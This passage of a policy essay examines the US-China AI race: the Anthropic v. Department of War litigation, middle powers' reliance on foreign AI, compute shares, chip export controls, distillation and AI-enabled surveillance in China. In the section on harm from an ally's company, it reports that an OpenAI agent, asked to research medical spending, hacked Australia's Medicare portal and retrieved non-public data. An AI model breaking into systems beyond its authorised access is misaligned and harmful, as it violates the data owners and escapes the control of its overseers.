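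The judges in Washington deferred much more to the government. In its order of 8 April, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit declined to intervene while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and that he had stayed within his authority. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary instead of Congress's own account of the threats it had in mind. On 20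 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would.

The dispute is weaker evidence about AI rivalry than it first appears, because the government's case was about trust and military control, and the April order cited a war already under way rather than competition with China. These events also can't explain the fall in America's democracy score, because that score was for 2025. But they do indicate how far a government can go once it invokes national security. Anthropic told the court in October that letting the ruling stand would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

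Automated surveillance and weapons also affect citizens' leverage. Some people ordered to spy on others or fire weapons may refuse if they think the order is wrong. When software does these jobs, the only refusal may come from the company that supplies it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal was unlikely to prevent the uses it objected to. A law passed by Congress would apply to every supplier.

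### Security oversight as democratic control

Americans elect their president and Congress but not Anthropic's managers, so if a company can decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, it has taken some power from the voters. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its product.

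This argument has some merit. The under secretary, Emil Michael, testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander should have to wait for a company's permission in the middle of an operation. Two of the judges in Washington also worried about relying on a model that might not do what the government wants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But that concern applies to every AI supplier, and the department could have avoided the phone calls by buying from another company. It didn't need to forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

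The same reasoning gives some support to the June withdrawal. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious harm abroad, and most people would want an elected government to be able to stop its release. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The disagreement is therefore mainly about how the government should block a release.

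Nuclear energy is a useful precedent for AI. In 1946 Congress put nuclear materials under a civilian commission and created a joint committee of its own members to oversee it. The system was strict and very secretive, but elected legislators had designed it and could change it, as they did in 1954 when they allowed private companies to build reactors. Congress has passed nothing similar for frontier AI models.

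Those who put security first can also reply that a militarily weak democracy may lose the institutions that critics of rivalry want to protect. Between April and July 1940, German invasions ended democratic government in Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France. A democracy that holds off an invader may still have to suspend normal politics. Ukraine, under martial law, postponed the parliamentary election due in 2023 and the presidential election due in 2024. If strength in AI deters an attack, it also prevents the kind of emergency in which governments take the most power.

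This is a good reason for democracies to defend themselves, but it doesn't show which checks at home they have to give up. Friedberg argues that the United States gave up few of them in the Cold War and was stronger for it. Those checks worked partly because the government needed the cooperation of taxpayers, recruits and many companies, who could withhold it until they got something in return. If an AI programme depended on a handful of developers and far fewer soldiers and workers, Congress and the courts would have to do more to check the government.

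## Democracies that depend on other countries' AI

Australians, Germans and South Koreans use American companies' AI models but, unlike Americans, cannot vote for the Congress that regulates those companies. For most democracies, the contest between the United States and China is therefore partly a question of how far they can trust the United States.

Democracies that depend on other countries' AI differ in what they can offer and what they lack. Taiwan and South Korea have industries that every frontier developer needs, but both rely on American help, Taiwan against a stronger China and South Korea against a nuclear-armed North Korea. Japanese companies sell chipmaking machines and materials to the world, but few of them train leading models. The United Kingdom has excellent researchers and has tied itself closely to American companies. The European Union regulates a rich market that has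 very little compute. India has a huge market and has long bought from rival powers. Australia can offer minerals, land and sunshine.

### Access that another government can end

In *The AI Divide*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) describe a trap for middle powers, meaning states with economic and diplomatic weight that don't build leading frontier models. Their access to the best AI depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. They suffer the disruption AI causes whether or not they share its benefits, and they have little influence over how companies develop it.

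Clancy and Naugle compare states that depend on foreign AI to air forces that buy foreign jets and so always rely on a foreign supplier. AI leaves the buyer even more exposed. An air force keeps its jets if relations with the supplier's country worsen, but a hospital that uses an American model sends every question to an American company's computers and loses the service if the company cuts it off. Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that nobody can stockpile such a service. Running the model in a domestic data centre gives a government more control, but the chips still need replacing and the model soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

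They concede that a cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need frontier AI to function, but they expect that to change. As evidence that the great powers would exploit the dependence, they cite China's restrictions on rare earth exports, American pressure on Denmark over Greenland, and a technology deal with Britain that Washington reportedly suspended in December 2025 over British food safety standards. None of these cases involved cutting off AI. American allies did lose access when Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June, though Washington wasn't trying to extract anything from them. Segal adds that companies could also decide to cut off weaker states, for example in a dispute over taxes.

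The United States still seems unlikely to deliberately cut off a major ally's access to AI for long, because American companies would lose revenue and their customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. But the threat of a short cut-off could be enough to win a concession in a trade negotiation.

These countries face the dangers of AI however good their access to it is. A criminal gang can use AI to attack a German hospital whether or not Germany has a frontier laboratory. Winter-Levy and Leicht worry that attackers may need only an older model while defenders need the newest one. If so, a country's safety could depend on whether a foreign company chooses it as an early partner, as Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview.

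### Shares of the world's computing capacity

The newest figures come from the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the totals since 2022, and *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports the American share for the first half of 2026.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of large AI clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Segal |
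| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute acquired, January to June 2026 | 78% | not reported | 何 |

China's share may not have fallen, because the 15 percent figure from May 2025 covers clusters and the later 10 percent figure covers chips. 何 writes that China has about 18 percent of the world total by number of chips, but many of them are slower models. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its data centres.

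The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon cluster for Anthropic in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known cluster in operation.

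Even these figures overstate how much the host countries control. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya would count toward Kenya's share, but Microsoft would run it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosting is still useful because a government can tax, inspect and regulate a building on its own soil.

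A country has to expand its capacity very fast just to keep its share of the world total. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI (2026). If that continues, a country that has 5 percent now and doubles its capacity in a year will end the year with about 3 percent.

High electricity prices are only a small part of Europe's problem, so faster permits and grid connections would probably help it more than subsidised power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. In their model, a one-year delay cost $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. New data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank paper covering 85 countries, similarly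 found that the cost of producing compute varies by only 12 to 20 percent, because everyone pays much the same for the hardware.

### Where the United States and China depend on others

Production of AI chips depends on a few companies in smaller democracies. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Every advanced chip factory needs these machines and ASML's continuing help to run them. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

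Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical parts: processor wafers, the packaging that joins a chip's pieces, and high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it running. TSMC supplies the wafers and packaging, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the memory. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028.

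This gives the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea leverage, but it is hard to use. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the US government also has influence over the company, and it has already pressed the Dutch government to keep the best machines from China. Refusing to sell new machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips and would hurt buyers everywhere, including in Europe, whereas an American company can cut off one country's access to a model in minutes. The chokepoints are therefore more useful for deterring a permanent exclusion from AI than for winning an ordinary trade dispute.

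Democracies that depend on other countries' AI also need leverage that lasts. Winter-Levy and Leicht contrast ASML, whose customers keep needing its machines, with India's large stores of professional data, which could lose their bargaining value once Indian companies have sold them.

Many governments seem to overlook their own positions in the AI supply chain. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared the positions of 47 countries and territories with 117 policy documents. A third of the 137 inputs they identified appear in none of the documents. They also warn that hosting a company's headquarters or a factory does not by itself give a government control. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one, so the Swiss government may have little power over what those companies make abroad.

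### What the chip plants mean for Taiwan's security

Taiwan's chip plants give the United States a reason to defend the island and China a reason not to wreck it. People often call this the silicon shield. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the American economy, which supports part of this idea.

If Taiwan's chip plants stopped, though, American AI developers would lose far more than Chinese ones. Most of the AI compute built since 2022 went to the United States, and American export controls keep the best Taiwanese-made chips from China. A Chinese government that believed it was losing a decisive contest over AI might see this imbalance as a reason to act against Taiwan. The plants therefore protect Taiwan less as Beijing comes to care more about AI relative to the rest of its economy.

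China wouldn't need to capture the plants to gain in this way. It probably couldn't run them for long anyway, since they need foreign machines, materials and maintenance.

The shield also depends on how much the United States needs Taiwan. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chip plants in the United States, and TSMC is building several in Arizona. This protects the supply of chips, including for other democracies, but each plant outside Taiwan reduces what Americans would lose if Taiwan fell. Taiwan therefore has good reason to keep its newest production methods at home, despite American interest in moving them elsewhere. The United States might still defend Taiwan without the shield, because it has other reasons to do so, such as its promises to Japan.

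### Harm from an ally's company

The companies a democracy depends on can also harm it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI staff were using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

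OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

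OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" but said there had been no broader compromise of the network (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). The case matters mainly because it was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026).

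No government ordered this attack, and an American lead over China would not have prevented it. Australia learned of it only because OpenAI reviewed its own records and chose to report what it found. The alliance did help afterwards. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. It promised money for Australian cyber defences, and in October one of its executives answered questions from lawmakers, who might have found a Chinese company much harder to question.

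The Australian government now has more support for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) notes that Australia is also a favoured site for AI data centres. A government that wants this investment may hesitate to regulate the investors strictly.

### Five strategies and their costs

**Alignment with one supplier.** Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, and American companies promised to invest £31 billion. The deal cost the British government little money, but the United States suspended it within three months. Pax Silica, an American initiative, is a more balanced kind of alignment, in which allies contribute to the chip supply chain in return for American technology. Its members still need minerals from countries outside the group, and Australia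 and India can't supply enough alone, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

A state can hedge by buying AI from several powers and playing them off against one another. France is planning a data centre venture with the United Arab Emirates worth more than $30 billion, which makes it less dependent on American capital. But its partner is an autocracy with close ties to China, and the most capable chips still come from a supply chain that the United States controls. Winter-Levy and Leicht's main example of hedging is Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) warned that the United States and China might leave other countries little room to choose.

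**National models.** In 2025 South Korea committed 530 billion won, about $390 million, to five companies building Korean models. The biggest American technology companies together spend that much on AI data centres about every five hours. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere also remain behind the frontier, and Winter-Levy and Leicht see no sign that the gap is narrowing. Companies and security agencies will usually prefer the best model they can get, so a national one may struggle to pay for itself. It could still be worth having as a fallback, or for secret work that a government won't send abroad.

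**Open-weight models.** Singapore, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy, has a S$70 million national programme for models that handle South-East Asian languages. In November 2025 the programme's developers released a version built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Any democracy could do the same, and because nobody can withdraw a copy it has saved, this is the nearest thing to a stockpile of AI. But the copy will become outdated, it needs chips to run on, and Alibaba could stop publishing new versions. An adopted model may also have weak safeguards, as an American test of DeepSeek's model suggested.

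**Joint projects.** The European Union planned to put €20 billion into AI gigafactories, large computing centres that several countries would share. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas received its first chips that month and was running an estimated 100,000 chips by December. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction of the European centres had not begun.

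Even so, there is a good argument for pooling resources. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that states other than the United States and China share enough compute to make their dependence reversible, and that each specialise in what it does best. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* suggests that a large combined market may sometimes matter more than national self-sufficiency. The main difficulty is getting many governments to act as quickly as one company.

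A state could combine these strategies by buying the best American models for most purposes and keeping an open-weight model on its own hardware for essential services. How well this protects the state depends on the task. A year-old model may do a hospital's paperwork nearly as well as a new one, in which case the backup is inexpensive protection against losing access. But if defending a power grid requires the newest model available, the state needs continued access to American models, which favours alignment with the United States.

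Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This fits Ding's argument that diffusion matters more than invention. But a country that succeeds in using foreign AI throughout its hospitals, ministries and factories would also have much more to lose if another government or a company withdrew it.

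## How far ahead the United States is and whether the lead can last

On most measures in 2026, the best American models were about four to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and the United States had roughly seven to nine times as much compute as China. How long these advantages last partly determines whether a lead is worth pursuing and how much power it could bring. The lead in models is also shorter than one would expect from such a large advantage in compute.

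### How far behind Chinese models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. American developers have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

At the start of 2026 the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154 and the best Chinese models scored about 145. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the gap of roughly 9 points equals seven or eight months of progress. But individual scores are uncertain, and the likely range for Gemini 3 Pro, 151.5 to 159.4, spans more than six months of progress.

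The record had reached 174 by November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter that month. If China's average lag of seven months still held, its best model would have scored about 166, a figure projected from the trend rather than measured by a test.

The conversion from points to months also changes when progress speeds up. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which were largely Chinese, trailed the best closed models by 8 points, or four months, by Epoch AI's count. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months, so scores at the top must have been rising at more like 24 points a year.

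In April, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models. The Decoder noted that CAISI's results showed a widening gap while independent measures showed a steady one, and suspected a political agenda. CAISI's next result doesn't fit that suspicion very well, because its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that Chinese model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of only six months.

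Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag in cyber skills, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. Leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the overall American lead at six to nine months in November.

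| Measure | Lag behind the best American models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| CAISI tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| CAISI tests of GLM-5.2, July 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| AISI cyber tests of open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
| Dan Wang's estimate, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Freedom Frequency |

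Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, down from at least 17.5 points in 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But a percentage doesn't show how many months China needs to catch up, and it shrinks automatically on tests that have become too easy. In CAISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got 99 percent on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, about the same as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private CAISI test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42 percent and Mythos Preview got 80. Developers may be tuning their models to public tests, or the private test may just be harder.

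Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, also compared better with American models in early reports than in a later government assessment. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. When asked to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for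 20 flaws on average.

### What the scores leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but companies don't release everything they build. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one person estimated the lag at under two months, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored slightly better than a Claude model released in February. Someone pointed out in reply that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, whereas Moonshot had probably released its model within weeks of finishing it. On that basis, the true gap was closer to six months.

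A hospital can choose only among released models, so the gap between those is the one that matters to it. The gap between unreleased models matters more to an intelligence service that gets early access, or to a laboratory that uses its best model for research.

Scores also don't measure price. Axios reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in one test of general answers and cost 40 percent less. A company that uses AI for millions of routine tasks might reasonably prefer it to a better but more expensive model.

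### The gap in chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the number of chips by their performance puts Huawei's total output of computing power at about 4 percent of Nvidia's. Anthropic cites a projection that this share will fall to 2 percent in 2027.

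Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't fit as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because export controls keep the best chip-printing machines out of China. Huawei is trying to compensate by making its chips larger and by wiring 8,192 of them into one system, whereas Nvidia links 72 in a rack. But larger chips have more defects, and links between distant chips are slower. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

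Satellite images give a partial check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power they could use and how many chips they could run. They estimated that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, or about eight times as much if Horinger is at the top of its range.

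Comparing single sites doesn't measure the gap between countries, since China could spread its chips over more sites. But the national estimates are similar. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one and Parrack at nine to one.

Money is part of the reason. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home. This shortage makes Anthropic's scenario, in which Huawei data centres spread through poorer countries, less likely in the near term. Chinese models can still spread, because foreign data centres run them on American chips. Bresnick (2026)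 argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that this undermines American aims.

### How the chip controls work and how buyers get round them

The licensing rules that began in 2022 apply to chips above set performance limits. They cover chips made in Taiwan too, because the factories there use American technology. Officials can also put a company on the Entity List, and sellers then need a licence to supply it, even outside China.

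Smugglers get round the licence by selling chips to a buyer in another country, who passes them on. In the largest known case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Renting compute abroad was simpler, and until November 2026 it was generally legal. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres.

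Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and were on course for 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If all 1.5 million chips Huawei produces in 2026 matched its best one, which Somala and Bye estimate does half the work of an H100, they would equal 750,000 H100s. Rented American chips therefore gave Chinese developers at least as much compute as a year of Huawei's production.

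A few days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American compute abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* calls it the biggest step on technology controls of Trump's second term. The rule also requires licences for five countries where diversion is likely, most of them in South-East Asia. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. It is too early to know how well these measures will work. Customs officers can inspect shipped servers, but enforcing the rental rule depends on data-centre owners finding out who is behind each account.

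Washington kept another route open while closing this one. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the American government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is older than Nvidia's B300, but its raw speed is about the same as an H100's and roughly twice that of Huawei's best chip of 2026. Supporters of such sales, including Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang, say the sales keep China dependent on American technology and that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips sooner.

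Rhodium Group's two scenarios are a good test of this argument. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. In the other, it stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. For each, the table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
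|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right that strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, the United States would have five times as much compute as China in 2030, the same lead as with looser controls and slow Chinese growth. It would, however, have lost sales. If Chinese production grows at the same speed either way, strict controls leave the United States further ahead. The scenarios stop at 2030, though, and a strong Chinese chip industry would matter more after that. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy somewhere between strict and looser controls.

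On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies would need permission to install restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already released as open source, so countries that rely on existing open-weight models would largely keep them.

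### What distillation can explain

In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, including worked solutions to hard problems. This saves time and money because the developer can skip much of the experimental research that another company paid for to teach the stronger model to solve those problems.

Distillation has limits as a way of catching up. Developers can only copy models that they can use, so a company that holds a model back for three months also delays its rivals' copying. A copy is weaker on tasks that aren't covered by the answers it was trained on. Distillation also takes compute to train the new model, so chip controls and limits on copying reinforce each other.

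Anthropic and at least part of the American government attribute much of China's progress to distillation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder thinks that Kimi K3's weakness in cyber tests supports the accusation. Distillation could explain the weakness because public versions of American models refuse many requests to write attacks, which would leave fewer answers to copy. But the model could also be weak without distillation if Moonshot put little effort into cyber skills.

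Other evidence points to ordinary development. Kimi K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, according to scaling01, and larger models usually perform better. In the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which the accused companies are best placed to do.

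### Compute, algorithms and the length of a lead

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that most gains in AI had historically come from using more compute, and that talent, data and algorithms were irrelevant without enough of it. But on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

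China can manage a training run of that size. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips at Horinger achieved 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the site could complete 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Huawei's chips may well be less efficient in practice, but even at half that rate the run would take about ten weeks. So if Kaplan is right, a shortage of chips for the final training run doesn't explain why Chinese models are behind.

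The two statements can be reconciled, because algorithmic progress could itself depend on compute even though the finished model takes relatively little of it. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic argued in May that finding better algorithms takes a great many experiments. A laboratory may try hundreds of ideas before it trains the model it releases. It also needs chips to serve its customers.

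If a model's quality depends mainly on the compute that goes into it, the American lead should last about as long as the chip gap, into the 2030s on Somala and Bye's estimates. If it depends mainly on algorithms, the lead lasts only until rivals learn them. Rivals can do that by reading papers, hiring staff, making the same discoveries or stealing files, none of which customs checks can prevent.

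A rough calculation shows how a large compute advantage can produce a short lead. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year, which is about 3.5-fold in eight months. If both laboratories learn of new algorithms at the same time, the Chinese laboratory could therefore match today's American model in about eight months without more chips. If its compute also grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's total, it would need only five months.

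| American advantage in compute | Lag if Chinese compute stays flat | Lag if Chinese compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 7 times | 13 months | 8 months |
| 20 times | 20 months | 12 months |

The top row is close to the lags testers have measured. This suggests the difference in compute could account for most of the current gap if Chinese laboratories get new algorithms quickly, through distillation or their own research.

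The other rows bear on Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Rhodium Group expects strict controls to double the national compute gap in 2027. If the gap between laboratories also doubled, from 3.5 to 7 times, the lag would reach 12 months only if Chinese compute hardly grew. Otherwise American laboratories would also have to keep their best algorithms secret for months. They have had little success keeping such secrets from each other. According to Epoch AI, no model since GPT-4, which led for about a year, has stayed at the top of the index for much more than three months, so the laboratories must be learning the same things at about the same time.

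China could also narrow the gap without new chips by pooling its existing ones in one laboratory. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China and five companies share it equally, each has 1.8 times as much as a Chinese laboratory with all of China's compute. Pooling would leave other Chinese companies without chips to run their own models, and the Chinese government has shown little sign of attempting it.

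All of this could change if AI takes over AI research. Rhodium Group says the main disagreement over controls is whether that would give the leader a decisive advantage or only speed up progress gradually. Anthropic expects the advantage to compound. A rival that stole a model capable of such research would have a model as good as the leader's, but would still have to run it on its own chips. With a ninth of the compute, it could run only about a ninth as many copies.

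## Whether AI strengthens autocracies more than democracies

AI might help autocrats stay in power, make their economies more inventive, or make their armed forces stronger, and evidence for one of these effects is of little use in judging the others. Better surveillance in China, for example, is bad for Chinese dissidents but doesn't by itself make Taiwan less safe. A government can be hard to overthrow and still be poor or weak in war. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948 in one of the world's poorest countries, and the Soviet Union matched American nuclear forces while its civilian economy stagnated.

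### Cheaper surveillance and fewer people who can refuse

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 residents, plus informers. Cameras with facial recognition can now follow people through a city, and language models can read their messages, with far less labour.

Police and soldiers can disobey orders to suppress protests. On 9 October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, argues that automated police and armies would weaken this check. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, also argues that AI helps autocrats solve the problem of subordinates' loyalty. Democracies can automate their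 police too, which would somewhat reduce their citizens' leverage, but an autocrat has no independent courts to stop him. He can also order companies to hand over data and steer money to those whose products he wants.

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats keep control comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts and the product records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. In one contract, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

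When unrest rose in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, the police there bought more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in unrest. To test whether unrest was the cause, the economists looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunder, on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether people turn out to protest but has no obvious link to police purchases. This method gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

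They then asked whether the purchases reduced later unrest. The economists compared prefectures with different amounts of police AI during weather that usually goes with unrest. They did this because the police buy most where they expect trouble, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect, so a general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

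The finding that AI suppresses unrest is less certain than the finding that unrest leads police to buy AI. The effect on unrest is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in two of the four versions of the main calculation. The data also end before language models came into wide use. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Facial recognition probably helped local police prevent some protests, which is a much smaller effect than keeping the Communist Party in power.

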